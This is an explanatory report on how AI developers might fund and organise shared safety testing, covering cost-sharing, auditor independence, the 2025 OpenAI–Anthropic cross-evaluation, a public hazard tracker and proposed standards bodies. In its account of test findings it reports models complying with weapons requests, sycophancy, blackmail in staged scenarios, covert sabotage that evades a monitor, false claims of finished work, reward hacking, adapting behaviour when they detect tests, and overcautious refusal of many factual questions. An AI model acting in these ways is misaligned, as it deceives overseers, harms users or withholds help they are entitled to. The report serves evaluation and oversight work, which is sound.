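| In proportion to the cost of going alone | $6.25M | $12.5M | $31.25M | Nobody |
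| By layer | $3.3M | $8.3M | $38.3M | Nobody |

Economists call this the airport problem, because a runway long enough for the largest aircraft also serves the smaller ones. Littlechild and Owen showed in 1973 that charging by layer gives each user its "Shapley value", which is the average amount it adds to the cost across all the orders in which users could join. A adds $10 million if it joins first and nothing otherwise. It joins first in a third of the orders, so it pays $3.3 million.

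Charging by layer works only if the facility can keep developers out of layers they have not paid for. Otherwise B could claim to need only the basic equipment, save $5 million and use the rest anyway. The rule suits a building or a computer network much better than it suits published research.

The rule can also penalise caution. If C needs more testing because its models are more dangerous, it is reasonable for C to pay more. But C may also pay more just because it has stricter standards than the others. A coalition can reduce this problem by basing each developer's layer on what its models can do, not on how much testing the developer asks for.

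### Revenue, fees and contributions in kind

Equal shares are easiest to run when members are of similar size and have equal power. Each voting member of the Forum appoints one director, so a flat fee would buy each the same formal influence. A coalition that wants smaller members needs a sliding scale. The AAIF, a Linux Foundation project on AI agents, charges companies new to the foundation $370,000 for its top level of membership and $220,000 for the second. Fees at the third level range from $10,000 for companies with fewer than 100 employees to $95,000 for those with 5,000 or more.

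Headcount is a poor basis for dividing the cost among AI developers, since a company with few employees can train a very powerful model. Revenue is a better guide to what a company can afford. Computing power is probably a better guide to the risk a company creates, but developers keep those figures confidential. An outside accountant could collect them and tell each member only what it owes, which would also reduce the members' risk of breaching competition law.

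Fees per test discourage testing, although they seem fair because those who use the service pay for it. A facility that costs $50 million a year and runs 500 tests must charge $100,000 for each to cover its costs. If developers respond by halving the number of tests, the fee has to nearly double, because most of the cost is fixed. Members can instead cover the fixed cost through dues, so that the facility charges only what an extra test costs, such as the electricity and the testers' time.

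Contributions in kind suit developers that have computing power and engineers to spare but do not want to pay cash. The AI Alliance, a group of organisations that work on open AI, charges nothing for membership of its community arm but expects members to contribute time, talent or other assets to at least one project. Such contributions are hard to value. A developer that lends the 1,000 chips from the earlier example might claim $2.2 million at the market price, even if running them costs half that. The members should agree on a price list beforehand and count only resources that the programme uses.

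### When a government matches the money

A government can offer to match developers' contributions dollar for dollar, but this can leave the total amount of safety work unchanged. In the earlier five-developer example, with a return of 30 cents on the dollar, the stable coalition had four members, which paid $100 million each.

If the government matches contributions, each dollar a developer pays buys two dollars of work, so the return doubles to 60 cents and the stable coalition shrinks to two. Those two pay $200 million and the government adds $200 million, so the total is still $400 million. The public money has only replaced what two other developers would have paid.

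The government can do much better if it matches contributions only when all five developers pay. A developer that drops out gains $120 million from the unmatched work of the other four, but it gains $200 million by staying. All five therefore contribute, and the programme grows to $1 billion. This depends on the government keeping its word and paying nothing if one developer refuses.

### What SEMATECH did to its members' own research

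Fourteen rival US chip makers set up a consortium called SEMATECH in 1987 to pool money for research into better ways of making semiconductors. Japanese competitors were gaining on them at the time. Members paid 1% of their chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million a year. The federal government added about $100 million a year, roughly half the budget.

Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-Tech R&D Subsidies*, tested two ideas about how the SEMATECH consortium would affect its members' research spending. Spending should have risen if the consortium committed members to work that each would otherwise have left to the others, and fallen if it let them share work that each had been doing separately. They compared members with other American chip companies, before and after SEMATECH began.

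Irwin and Klenow estimated that SEMATECH's members cut their research spending by about 9%, or $300 million a year, compared with what they would otherwise have spent. That reduction was larger than SEMATECH's annual budget of about $200 million. Irwin and Klenow thought it was consistent with members sharing work and getting more from each dollar. It also weakened the case for the federal subsidy, because companies that save money by cooperating have a reason to fund the cooperation themselves. SEMATECH did continue after federal funding ended in 1996.

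The study measured spending, so it cannot show whether the members gave up duplicated or useful work. Companies also chose whether to join, and members may have differed from other chip makers in ways that the comparison did not account for. Still, the study suggests that not every pooled dollar should be counted as an extra dollar of research.

A similar cut by AI developers would be harmless if it meant that five companies stopped building nearly identical test suites, but harmful if they used their membership as a reason to shrink the teams that look for unfamiliar dangers. Competition limits cuts to chip research more than it limits cuts to research on rare catastrophes.

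A coalition could ask members to report their own safety staff and computing power before they join and each year afterwards. It could also require them to maintain spending on work that the shared programme does not cover. But a ban on all cuts to members' own safety spending would prevent the savings that make pooling worthwhile.

SEMATECH's members were also wary of revealing their own manufacturing methods, so the consortium turned towards improving the equipment they all bought from suppliers. Three of the 14 founders left in the early 1990s, and some departing companies objected to this shift. AI developers may likewise find it easier to pay for common test equipment than for research close to their products, and those that want other research may leave.

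### Insurers as payers

Insurers are promising funders of safety research because they lose money when the systems they cover cause accidents, and they do not sell AI models. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) urge insurers to support a common research body for AI agents. They cite the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund to crash-test cars, and Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity.

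AI gives insurers a reason to pay for research together. According to Trout and colleagues, more than 80% of business deployments depend on three model providers. A single flaw could therefore produce claims under thousands of policies at once, and no insurer can protect itself by spreading its business across many customers.

Insurers can avoid the risk of AI accidents more cheaply by refusing to cover them than by funding safety research. Some have begun to exclude AI from their policies, and an insurer that will not pay for AI accidents has little reason to fund research into preventing them. Insurers also have their own free-rider problem, since research that makes agents safer helps every company that insures them. Even insurers that offer cover limit what they will pay, so the losses from a large catastrophe would mostly fall on other people.

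For these extreme risks, Trout and colleagues suggest that frontier developers form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. Members would cover one another's accidents, so each would have a financial reason to pay for common research and to watch the others' safeguards. But a mutual with three or four members could not spread a very large loss far, and would probably need government support. Trout and several of the other contributors work for insurers, so they would benefit if the market grew.

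### When the tested pay the testers

A body that depends on developers for its income may hesitate to fail their models. This concern applies to Demis Hassabis's proposed standards body, which, according to TechCentral, would test the laboratories that fund it and have a majority of independent technical experts on its board. That majority helps, but the board would still have to worry about its budget if a large funder threatened to leave.

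An experiment in Gujarat, India, shows how much the method of payment can matter. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013) randomly selected some factories for a different system. A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, the researchers assigned them to factories at random, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories cut their pollution.

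Judging an AI model is harder than measuring smoke, and it is harder to hide who pays when there are only a few developers instead of hundreds of factories. But a coalition could copy all the main features of the factory scheme. Developers would pay into a common pool, the testing body would choose the testers and pay them a fixed fee, and a second team would repeat a random sample of tests.

The AI Safety Fund has moved in the other direction, from an outside administrator to the Frontier Model Forum itself. The Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* named the Meridian Institute as administrator, with advice from a committee of independent experts. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum took over. The Forum answers to a board that includes companies that helped pay for the fund. The second round of grants still supported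 work that could embarrass developers, including Apollo Research's tools for catching AI agents that scheme. An outside committee with the final say over grants would give researchers more assurance that such support will last.

A departure also does less damage when more members share the cost equally. It removes 17% of the income if there are six members, and 33% if there are three. Larger coalitions are therefore better able to pay for independent tests, even if smaller ones find it easier to agree. The layered split in the earlier example is riskier still, because C pays 77% of the bill and could close the facility by leaving.

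C should therefore pay its share of the building cost at the start, before the facility tests any of its models. For running costs, members can commit to several years of dues and give long notice before they leave. The Frontier Model Forum already requires a three-year commitment. A reserve also helps, provided it is in cash. The Forum had net assets of about $975,000 in June 2024, almost as much as it had spent that year, but about half of its assets was money it had not yet received.

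Developers can also put pressure on testers without cutting their funding. A company that dislikes a result could keep paying its dues but give the testers slower access to its next model, or lend them fewer engineers. The funding agreement should therefore specify the access and staff time each member must provide, as well as the money.

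## Testing one another's models

In a joint evaluation, developers test each other's models or put the same models through agreed tests. OpenAI and Anthropic carried out the best-documented example in the summer of 2025. They chose models and risks, agreed on access, ran the tests, shared the results with each other and then published them. Both later reported progress on the faults the tests had found. Other developers could follow the same sequence.

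### Choosing the models, risks and settings

Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company also ran its tests on its own models for comparison. All six models were already on sale. Newer ones have since replaced them, so the results now matter mostly as evidence about cross-testing.

Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted to know what the models tend to do in difficult situations, not how often such situations arise. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests for sycophancy (excessive agreement and praise), help with misuse, whistleblowing, self-preservation and the ability to evade oversight. OpenAI (2025) tested whether models follow the right instructions when instructions conflict, resist jailbreaks, invent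 facts or scheme, for example by lying about their work.

Each company tested the other's models through the public API, which lets outside software send requests to a model. Both relaxed some safeguards that would have interfered with the tests, and describe these only as external to the model. The results therefore apply to the models and not to products such as ChatGPT, which can have further instructions and filters.

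OpenAI could examine Anthropic's models more fully than Anthropic could examine OpenAI's. OpenAI could read and quote the reasoning that Claude wrote before answering. Anthropic could not use any test that relied on a model's private reasoning, and it left out OpenAI's flagship, o3-pro, because Anthropic's tools did not work with that model's interface.

### What Anthropic found

In Anthropic's most labour-intensive test, a version of Claude Opus 4 acted as an auditor. Starting from 250 written prompts, it simulated both the user and the environment in thousands of long conversations. Another copy of Opus 4 scored the tested model's behaviour, and could not see which model it was scoring unless the model named itself.

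When the system prompt encouraged it, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped simulated users who asked for drug recipes, bomb instructions or advice on terrorist attacks. A direct request was usually enough. Opus 4 did many of the same things but resisted more, and Sonnet 4 was about as cautious as o3. The auditor gave o3 a high score for refusing harmless requests in about 4% of its conversations, and Sonnet 4 in less than 1%.

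Every model except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy. In the worst cases, a model advised a deluded user to seek help, then encouraged the delusion a few messages later. All the models occasionally reported apparent large-scale wrongdoing to outsiders, and Opus 4 did so slightly more often than the rest.

Anthropic also ran three smaller sets of tests:

- **Blackmail.** In invented workplace scenarios, o3 resorted to blackmail in 9% of samples and o4-mini in 1%. Anthropic had to modify the scenarios for these two models, so it does not compare the figures with those for the others.
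- **Hidden sabotage.** Models had to complete an ordinary task and a harmful one without a monitoring model noticing the second. The Claude models succeeded more often, mostly because they coped better with Anthropic's software.
- **Open-ended auditing.** A second automated auditor searched each model for harmful behaviour 50 times, taking about half an hour each time. Here o3 did no better than the Claude models.

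Bowman and colleagues concluded that no model was egregiously misaligned, but that all of them behaved worryingly in at least some simulations.

### What OpenAI found

Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all got perfect scores for protecting a password hidden in their instructions. The two Claude models were slightly better than o3 at following their standing instructions when a user pressed them to do otherwise.

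For one jailbreak test, OpenAI disguised each of 60 prohibited questions in about 20 ways. The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini. After reading the answers, OpenAI's researchers concluded that most of this gap came from the automatic grader, which had marked some careful answers as failures. But the Claude models were vulnerable to harmful requests phrased in the past tense, as questions about history.

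The Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of factual questions when they could not look anything up. In a test about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models, but it also made up more answers. Which result is better depends on whether a wrong answer would do more harm than no answer, as it may in medicine.

The scheming tests placed models in 13 scenarios, 100 times each. In one, a model faced an impossible programming task and could falsely claim to have finished it. On average, o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least. OpenAI found almost no difference between the two companies' models, and no consistent sign that models that reason before answering scheme more or less than others.

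### Checking, fixing and publishing

The companies exchanged results before publication to reduce the chance of serious misunderstandings, which gave each a chance to object. They published on the same day, 27 August 2025. A stronger check would let the tested developer rerun a sample of the tests and rescore the answers.

OpenAI said that GPT-5, which it released in early August, improved on sycophancy, invented facts and misuse. Anthropic found significant progress on misuse and moderate progress on sycophancy in Claude Opus 4.1. But each company was judging its own model, and outsiders would have better evidence of improvement if each had rerun the failed tests on the other's new model. GPT-5 also came out only about a month after Anthropic finished testing, and OpenAI said that Anthropic's findings generally matched research it was already doing, so the exercise may have confirmed its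 priorities more than it changed them.

The companies differed on how much effort the tests took. OpenAI found them fairly straightforward to run, though it wanted more standard software for the next round. Bowman and colleagues reported a substantial logistical burden and expected such exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing. They thought developers could reach more people by releasing their test materials openly.

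### The second round and wider tests in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and their lawyers discussed a more formal, legally binding agreement to stress-test each other's models, according to 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, which relays a report by The Information. Each company would again get API access to the other's commercial models, but not to unreleased ones, and would promise not to keep the other's data.

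Accounts conflict on the outcome of talks between OpenAI and Anthropic about testing each other's models. The Information's headline, *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*, puts the near-agreement in the past, but *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) described the talks as still going on in late September. Two days after Rai's article, *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026), relying on another outlet's summary, reported that the companies had abandoned the deal at the contract stage for unknown reasons. As of early December, no second round of testing was publicly known to have been completed.

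Ehsan guesses at some possible reasons. A rival would learn where a model breaks, and could use the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation. A written warning could also count against a developer in court if it released the model anyway, and Elon Musk has said the liability would be "enormous". The threat of liability may discourage companies from joining a programme, but it may also make the programme more effective by giving those that join a strong reason to fix faults.

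Outside testers ran most of the wider exercises of 2026. The safety company Gray Swan runs the same tests on many developers' models and publishes the results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Late in the year, the tracker had 17 sets of tests and reports on 78 models. One set measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent cheats to get a good score without doing the task properly. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

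Developers could learn from one another's strengths. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material it was reading. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time, compared with 94.3% for an open-weight model from Nvidia. The tracker measures these differences but doesn't require developers to explain their methods to one another.

### What pooling adds

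One developer can miss a dangerous behaviour simply because it is rare. If the behaviour appears in a share *p* of runs, the chance that *n* runs reveal it at least once is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a behaviour appears on average once in 1,000 runs, there is a 63% chance of seeing it at least once in 1,000 runs and a 95% chance in 3,000. In the table, each developer contributes 1,000 runs.

| How often the behaviour appears | One developer | Three developers | Six developers |
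|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 runs | 63% | 95% | 99.8% |
| Once in 10,000 runs | 10% | 26% | 45% |
| Once in 100,000 runs | 1% | 3% | 6% |

Rare behaviours can still matter, because a model that carries out a million tasks a day would show a one-in-10,000 behaviour about 100 times. Pooling test runs also makes a clean result more informative. If a behaviour never appears in 3,000 runs, testers can be 95% confident that its true rate under those conditions is below about one in 1,000. With only 1,000 clean runs, the same confidence would apply to a limit of about three in 1,000.

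These figures hold only if the runs are independent and the conditions match. If the 3,000 runs consist of 300 scenarios repeated ten times each, and whether the model misbehaves depends only on the scenario, the repeats add no information. The chance of finding a behaviour that one scenario in 1,000 would trigger is then 26%, not 95%. OpenAI's scheming tests included 1,300 runs per model but only 13 scenarios, and the results varied greatly between scenarios.

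Test conditions can differ in less obvious ways. If the behaviour requires tools, and the software at two of the three developers stops the model from using them, those two developers' 2,000 runs are useless and the chance of seeing the behaviour falls back to 63%.

Shared blind spots weaken the gain further. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a developer's tests contain nothing that could trigger the behaviour. One developer with 1,000 runs then has a 38% chance of finding it. If three developers each do 1,000 runs using the same tests, the chance rises to 57%, and even unlimited runs could not raise it above 60%. If each developer writes its own tests and their blind spots are unrelated, the chance with the same 3,000 runs is 76%.

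A developer with enough computing power could make 3,000 runs by itself, so the number of runs is a fairly weak reason to form a coalition. It would find it much harder to think of scenarios that its own staff would overlook. OpenAI found many of Anthropic's tests close to its own research, but valued those on whistleblowing and bizarre behaviour because they covered less familiar ground. The two companies probably shared many blind spots, so a third developer with a different approach might add more than one that only brings more computing power.

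Different developers' tests may also overlap because the developers consult the same experts. Apollo Research, which specialises in detecting scheming, helped design OpenAI's scenarios, and Bowman and colleagues thank Apollo's head for facilitating the exercise. Apollo is now also one of OpenAI's outside evaluators. Such overlap is hard to avoid because good specialists are scarce, but a coalition should not count the same specialists' repeated advice as several independent opinions.

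### Four choices for the agreement

Testing released models carries less legal risk, but by then users have already encountered their faults. Bowman and colleagues took some comfort in OpenAI's models having been in use for a while, but this also left less for testing to uncover. Testing unreleased models can prevent harm, but it shows a competitor what the developer plans to release.

An outside tester can reduce that problem. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research will get access to some unreleased models. Two developers could each give such a tester their scenarios and learn only whether the other's model had failed. But they would lose some of the direct exchange between researchers that both companies valued in 2025.

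Developers also have to choose between their own tests and common ones. Their own tests are better at finding surprises, while common tests allow comparison, let a single research team test many developers' models, and save developers from arranging a separate exercise with each rival. For example, Anthropic and researchers at another developer, Thinking Machines Lab, generated over 300,000 scenarios that force a choice between competing principles, and found that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI often responded very differently.

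Common tests can also standardise a poor method too early. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic argued in November 2026 that single prompts and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave as a conversation develops. The best compromise seems to be for developers to share a small set of tests, replace it regularly, and each add tests of their own.

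Raw transcripts are worth sharing despite the risks. OpenAI discovered its grader's mistakes by reading the answers. If it had sent Anthropic only a summary of the scores, the summary would have included those mistakes. Because transcripts can contain dangerous instructions and show exactly which attacks worked, the tested developer should get all of them and the public an edited selection. The promise to keep no data in the proposed 2026 agreement would need an exception if "data" includes transcripts, because testers who delete them cannot answer later challenges to their results.

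Publication is the hardest of these choices for companies with secrets to protect. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that in early October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were seeking strict control over what outside evaluators could publish, although both had publicly supported editorial independence. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not seek to approve full reports but did remove confidential information.

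Information about a model's weaknesses can be both commercially sensitive and essential to judging its safety, so a promise to withhold only trade secrets leaves a lot of room for dispute over what to publish. Before testing, the developers could instead agree on a publication date and a short list of what may stay secret. A neutral person could settle disputes over the list. The published version should mark any omissions, so readers know that a safe-looking report may be incomplete.

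### How cross-tests mislead

A developer's tests may favour its own models even when nobody intends it. Anthropic ran most of its tests through software built for Claude, where GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with tools in about 6% of conversations. It also used Claude to score the answers. Tests can also favour the other developer's models. OpenAI had developed most of its scheming scenarios by looking for failures in its own smaller models, and its tests of conflicting instructions reused conversations in which particular OpenAI models had failed. Claude's good results there may be partly due to this.

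A ranking that changes when someone else supplies the test or grader is a warning sign. For example, Anthropic's first auditor rated o3 among the best models, but its second did not. Developers can have both companies' graders score the same random sample of answers, with the models' names removed, and ask people to read the answers the graders disagree on.

Differences in settings can also be misleading. OpenAI usually let the Claude models reason before answering, whereas Anthropic switched reasoning off in its main audit, so the two reports tested Claude Opus 4 under different conditions. In a test that asked models to act as a maths tutor without giving away answers, GPT-4.1 did markedly better when OpenAI put the instructions in a special developer message. OpenAI left those scores out of the comparison because Claude had no equivalent message. Testers should report one result under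 matched settings and another under the settings that the model's maker recommends, because neither is enough by itself if the two differ widely.

Test questions can also leak into training data, and a model may then pass because it was trained on them. Cross-testing adds to this risk, since a developer can see the requests sent to its own API. The promise not to keep data should therefore bind the company whose model is being tested as well as the tester. Gray Swan keeps its questions private to prevent such leaks. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that combines one test of its own with four public ones, which are easier for others to check but also easier to train on.

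A model that does much better on old questions than on new ones of similar difficulty was probably trained on the old ones, or something close to them. Developers can hold back part of each question set for this comparison. Anthropic favours open release, which makes it more important to keep writing new questions, because anyone can train on the published ones.

Models may also recognise a test and behave better than they otherwise would. In the 2025 exercise, Opus 4 wrote that a supervisor's request might be a test, and o3 suspected a trap in an impossible programming task. The problem has probably grown since. According to a headline in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety* news feed, OpenAI found that newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers.

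The clearest sign that a model has noticed a test is a remark about it in the model's reasoning, but a model can notice without writing that it has. More realistic tests help somewhat. When UK AISI replayed real tasks through its testing software, three Anthropic models could not reliably tell the replays from the originals. The models could still recognise UK AISI's safety scenarios to some extent, so finding no unsafe behaviour in those scenarios is encouraging but not conclusive.

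Companies may be tempted to use the results for marketing. Both developers warned in 2025 against precise comparisons, but VentureBeat presented the exercise to business readers as a way to help them choose models. Some competition over safety scores could be useful, and Gray Swan's co-founder hopes for a "race to the top", but a company might quote only its best score or pick a weak rival for comparison. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of Gray Swan's runs, while the newer Gemini 4 Neon did so in only 8.0%, so a competitor could make Google look very bad or fairly good by choosing which model to mention. Developers can agree beforehand that anyone who advertises a result must also give the model versions, the settings and the other side's objections.

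## Setting up a common testing body

If six developers each released four models a year and each tested all its rivals' releases, they would run 120 tests a year in total. A standing body could test each of the 24 models once. It could keep its staff, question sets and secure premises from one model to the next, and no developer would have to show a competitor an unreleased model.

In exchange, developers give up some control. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they settled the terms between themselves and either could have stopped. A standing body has to apply the same rules to companies that may dislike the results, so its founders need to answer five questions before it tests anything:

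1. Whose models does it cover? The rule can name companies or set a level of capability.
2. Does it only write standards, or does it also run tests? Standards cost less, but someone else then has to judge whether a model meets them.
3. What access does it get? It may see only the finished model, or also the model's private reasoning, versions without safeguards and records of training.
4. Who governs it, and who can dismiss its director?
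5. What happens when a model fails?

Deciding whether a failed test should block a model's release is hard because tests sometimes give wrong results. Suppose the body runs 20 tests, each with an independent 2% chance of failing a safe model. About a third of safe models would then fail at least one test. If the body blocked a model only after it had also failed a second, independent version of the same test, it would block fewer than 1% of safe models. But a test that catches 80% of dangerous models would then catch only 64%. One compromise is to delay the release after a single failure while people examine what the model did.

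### Hassabis's proposal

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Hassabis called on the United States to set up a standards body for frontier AI, using the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as his example. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy describe FINRA as an industry-funded body that oversees American brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency.

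The proposed body would choose a set of benchmarks and count any model that passed certain thresholds as "frontier-class". All other models would be exempt. The body would encourage developers of frontier-class models to publish technical details, protect their computer systems, vet key staff and put enough resources into safety research.

Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and the US national laboratories on national security tests, such as tests for cyberattacks and biological threats. It would also test for deception or attempts to get round safeguards. Once the process had proved reliable, a frontier-class model would have to pass before its developer could deploy it in the United States.

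Hassabis expects the body to write its first tests in consultation with the developers and to update them perhaps every quarter. Later it would write its own tests and keep them secret, so that developers could not train their models to pass them. Most of the money would probably come from industry. He would put independent technical experts and open-source representatives on the board but does not say how many seats they would have.

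Thirty days is probably enough to run automated tests that are ready in advance. It is a short time to study whether a model helps beginners with laboratory work, and it leaves little time to fix a fault found in the fourth week. A developer that has already announced a launch date will also press for a quick answer. The body could reduce that pressure by testing earlier versions during training, but it would need much more access than the proposal describes.

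Hassabis would update the thresholds regularly as AI improves. If they rise with the frontier, a developer seven months behind the leaders may never have to submit a model, even one as capable as those that worried the testers seven months earlier. If the thresholds stay fixed, more companies will reach them as AI development gets cheaper. The body could use a fixed threshold for each danger, such as help with biological weapons, and a moving one for general capability.

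Hassabis also suggests that the body could coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger became serious enough, though competition law would make that risky without new legislation. He told Axios that he wanted the body working before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). According to Fortune (2026), his supporters included the chief executives of two companies outside the frontier race, the payments company Block and the software company Box.

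Amodei wanted a stronger body, a federal agency that could block model releases from the day it opened. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares his plan to the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Hassabis also wants tests to become compulsory eventually. The two plans differ mainly on whether a body should prove that its tests work before it can stop a release, and on how much of the work a government should do itself.

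### What FINRA's record suggests

FINRA has powers that a voluntary AI body would lack. Federal law generally requires brokerage firms that deal with the public to join it, so a firm that dislikes its findings cannot leave and continue the same business. FINRA can also fine, suspend or expel its members. The SEC approves its rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

Even with these powers, FINRA's record is mixed. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) found that 7% of American financial advisers studied from 2005 to 2015 had misconduct on their records. Those advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those who did were working in the industry again within a year. FINRA's public database is useful because anyone can look up an adviser's record,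 but many offenders stayed in business. The study does not show whether a government agency would have done better.

FINRA also missed Bernard Madoff's huge investment fraud, although his brokerage firm was a member. FINRA said it had no authority over the advisory business he used for the fraud. The SEC did have authority and missed the fraud too, despite detailed warnings, so the case is a better argument for closing gaps in a watchdog's authority than for replacing self-regulation with a government agency. A body that tests AI models only before release would have such a gap, because developers use powerful models internally first. OpenAI's security failure in September 2026, for example, involved an internal model.

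In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled, at a preliminary stage of a case brought by Alpine Securities, that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. A private AI testing body with the legal power to keep models off the American market might face the same objection. It would need a government agency that could review its decisions quickly, because a delay of a few months can make a model obsolete.

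FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, so it can usually upset one of them without serious harm to itself. An AI testing body with three or six large members would find that much harder.

### From a federal plan to SAFA

Three days after Hassabis published his proposal, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop, according to Nguyen and colleagues. Officials drafted an executive order, but it stalled. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) attributes this to a lack of support within the administration. 李 blames public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang, and adds that the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more.

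The three companies went ahead without government oversight. Their plan models SAFA on FINRA, but has no equivalent of the law that makes brokers join FINRA or the agency that supervises it. SAFA would therefore depend on its members' goodwill, at least at first.

李 gives the fullest account of the plan, based on The Information's reporting from unnamed sources. SAFA would support outside tests of models before release and write rules for reporting safety and security incidents. It would also work out how developers should carry out their existing safety promises, and certify outside auditors. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should run tests itself. Some members wanted it to add to CAISI's existing tests, but they had not agreed how to divide the work.

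SAFA would be more powerful than the Frontier Model Forum, which concentrates on research, good practice and private warnings. SAFA's three founders all belong to the Forum, so they could be paying two bodies to write similar standards. It would be sensible for the Forum to keep handling confidential exchanges and for SAFA to set the rules that outsiders need to see. One sceptic who had worked with the Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating a new organisation.

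Possible leaders included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to President Trump, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser. Beth Barnes, who runs the testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano were possible scientific advisers. The working group had not yet approached everyone on its list. Christiano has expertise that few people share, but he sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which ties him to a company SAFA would oversee, and he advises CAISI, a government body whose work might overlap with SAFA's. Because there are so few specialists, SAFA will probably face such conflicts of interest often, and it will need rules on when advisers must step aside.

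Stan notes that the reports do not explain how SAFA would enforce its standards. Membership terms were also undecided. No launch had been confirmed as of early December 2026, so the end-of-year target looked doubtful, though the companies had also allowed for early 2027.

### The White House accord

The accord that six companies signed on 29 September asks each of them to check itself and then to let outsiders check the checks. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four layers:

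1. Internal controls monitor the model's capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and should also prevent models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
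4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

An auditor could approve a company's controls without testing the model much. For example, it might confirm that the company has an alarm for unauthorised internet access and that someone responds when it sounds. But the auditor may need to attack the system to find out whether a new model can get round the alarm.

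The National Law Review points out that the accord sets no qualifications for auditors, no standard of independence and no testing method. The companies do not have to publish the audits, and the accord does not specify what a board committee must do about a serious problem. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the accord a positive step in many ways but sees unanswered questions.

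SAFA could answer some of these questions by deciding who is qualified to audit a frontier developer. Its founders would then be helping to choose the standards for their own auditors, which is a good reason to give that decision to people from outside the industry. The signatories also acknowledged that turning the four layers into law over time might make sense.

The accord suits Meta better than SAFA does, because under the accord each company has its own auditor and committee. This may explain why Zuckerberg and Huang signed it after opposing a federal body.

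The table compares the three arrangements on the five questions.

| Question | Hassabis's proposal | SAFA, as reported | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose models? | Any above set benchmark thresholds | Those above a threshold SAFA would set; Meta probably not in the first round | The signatories' own |
| Standards or tests? | Both | Standards; its own tests undecided | Each company arranges audits; the companies meet to develop standards |
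| What access? | Models up to 30 days before release | Not reported | Left to each company and its auditor |
| Who governs? | A board with some independent experts, under federal oversight | Leaders not chosen; no government oversight | A committee of each company's board |
| What follows a failure? | Eventually, no deployment in the US | Not reported | The company should fix the problem; no penalty if it does not |

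### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator can notice problems that a pre-release test would miss. It could see whether staff ignored an alarm, whether the company changed a test after a bad result, or how a model behaved when engineers used it internally. It could also ask about a documented safeguard that nobody has switched on.

On 12 September 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access regardless of what other companies did, ETV Bharat reports. Sam Altman then pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment. OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators in November are a step in that direction. But Apollo Research will get access to some unreleased models, which is narrower than an employee's access to the company.

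In October, both developers were also seeking strict control over what outside evaluators could publish. An evaluator who can see everything but report only what the company approves is much less useful to rivals or the public than to the company. Amodei later proposed requiring embedded evaluators by law, which would help if the law also protected their right to report serious problems to a regulator.

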